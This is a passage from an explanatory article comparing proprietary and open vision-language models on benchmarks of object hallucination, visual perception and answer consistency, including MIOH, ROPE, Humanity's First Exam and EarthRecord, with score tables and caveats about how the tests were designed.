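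This is stronger evidence than the drop in the table, because separate questions, like a longer caption, give a model more chances to report an absent object. With an independent 5% risk per image, the risk of at least one such error over eight images is about 34%. Separate questions still did better, so the models must lose or mix up information when they process the images together. For anyone who uses these models to search a set of photos, asking about one photo at a time is safer, though it takes more requests.

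An older test showed a similar effect within a single image. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation), which has models name several marked objects in a photo. Models made more errors when naming all the objects together than when naming them one at a time. The mix of objects also affected the errors, which suggests that the models partly relied on shortcuts, such as expecting the next object to resemble the previous ones. The marked objects are all present in the photo, so ROPE's errors are wrong names rather than invented objects. POPE and most other presence tests cover one object per question, so they would miss the effect of naming several together.

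### Small open models against large proprietary ones

The open models in MIOH have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, according to their names. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both were among their developers' most capable models. Much larger open models already existed, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B. Min and colleagues ran all their experiments on four graphics cards, which may be why they left out the larger models.

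The 15-point gap therefore mixes two differences, between proprietary and open models and between large and small ones. Within each open family, the largest model beat the smallest, by between 2 and 11 points overall:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2B: 38.0% | 7B: 49.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B: 25.2% | 7B: 36.4% |
| Ovis2.5 | 2B: 32.7% | 9B: 37.3% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 0.5B: 27.2% | 7B: 30.9% |
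| InternVL3.5 | 1B: 30.7% | 8B: 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 44.3% | 7B: 46.5% |

For families with several versions of one size, the table uses versions with matching training. These gains don't show how a model with 70 billion parameters would perform, and larger or newer models did not always score higher. InternVL3.5-4B beat the 8B model in the table by 2.7 points, and Qwen2-VL-7B beat its successor of the same size.

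A model's score can change greatly during training. Min and colleagues tested InternVL3.5-8B at several stages of its training. On easy existence questions, one intermediate version scored 76.7% and the final version 34.0%. The last round of training is unlikely to have removed the model's ability to recognise everyday objects, so the final version may have answered in a format less suited to the test.

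Min and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the open models that scored highest on easy questions dropped the most on hard ones. The main reason may be that the weaker models' scores had little room to fall. A model that scores 25% on easy questions by guessing will also score about 25% on hard ones, so it will look perfectly robust.

### Humanity's First Exam: right every time

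The proprietary models tested on MIOH date from 2025. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, tests more recent ones, though not only for hallucination. Researchers wrote 544 questions for it that most people would find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the questions include an image and the other 228 are text only.

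The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four versions correctly every time it tries them. These are the results for the five best of 18 models:

| What counts as success | Score of the top five |
|---|---|
| one try at each question | 96% to 98% |
| at least one success in four tries | 100% |
| every version in a family right on every try | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

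A model answers each of a family's four versions four times and must get all 16 answers right to pass the family. If it were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the families. The actual scores are much higher, so the errors must cluster in a few families that a model repeatedly gets wrong.

Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families, the 95% margin of error on the winner's score is about 4.5 points either way. The way Google's researchers chose the questions may also have helped OpenAI. At least one of five earlier models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. Two of these models were from Google and two from Anthropic, but only one was from OpenAI. Models can share their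 predecessors' weaknesses, which caused a similar problem in DASH-B.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. They included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Since 58% of the questions have an image, a question with an image was at least about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. Reasoning longer before answering helped much less with these errors than with errors on text. These figures are not hallucination rates, because a model can miscount steaming mugs without inventing one, and because the questions were chosen for being ones that models failed, which makes errors more common than in ordinary use.

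High scores on this exam also don't mean that current models see as well as people. *HumanSightBench* (2026), from the same month, has 2,876 visual questions that its makers confirmed people can solve. The best of eight models got only 65.6% right within three tries.

### Recent models from both groups

*Humanity's First Exam* is of limited use for comparing proprietary models with open ones, because the 12 models in its main chart all come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But it shows how much proprietary models differ from each other. The weakest of the 12 passed only 18.6% of the families.

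*EarthRecord* (2026), a test from another field, includes recent proprietary and open models. The models answered each question about satellite images and land records three times. The table covers eight of the 12 models and shows how many of 226 questions each got right. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

| Model | Right all three times | Right at least once |
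|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 206 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 210 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 192 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 164 | 200 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 154 | 203 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 122 | 184 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 176 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 142 |

The best proprietary models lead, but DeepSeek Flash and Kimi K2.5 beat the proprietary models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna by a wide margin. The ranking also depends on whether a model has to answer a question correctly once or every time. DeepSeek Flash was right at least once on 11 more questions than GPT-6 Astra, but right every time on 20 fewer. Many of the questions require calculations from land records, so the results only partly reflect visual ability.

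Results on absent objects are also mixed. Proprietary models clearly led on DO-Bench even though the open models included InternVL2.5-78B, which suggests that size alone does not explain the proprietary lead on MIOH. But InternVL2.5-78B was about a year older than the proprietary models it was compared with. On MissingBench-Verified, where the models were closer in age, the open model Kimi K2.5 had the third-best average of the ten. Its lead over GPT-5.2 was only about four of the 236 answers, so the two are best regarded as level.

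Google's models came first on DO-Bench, MissingBench-Verified and, narrowly, MIOH, while OpenAI's took the top two places on *Humanity's First Exam*. This could reflect a real difference between avoiding hallucinations and answering consistently, or just that the later test included newer models. The first three tests did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, so their results can't show which explanation is right.
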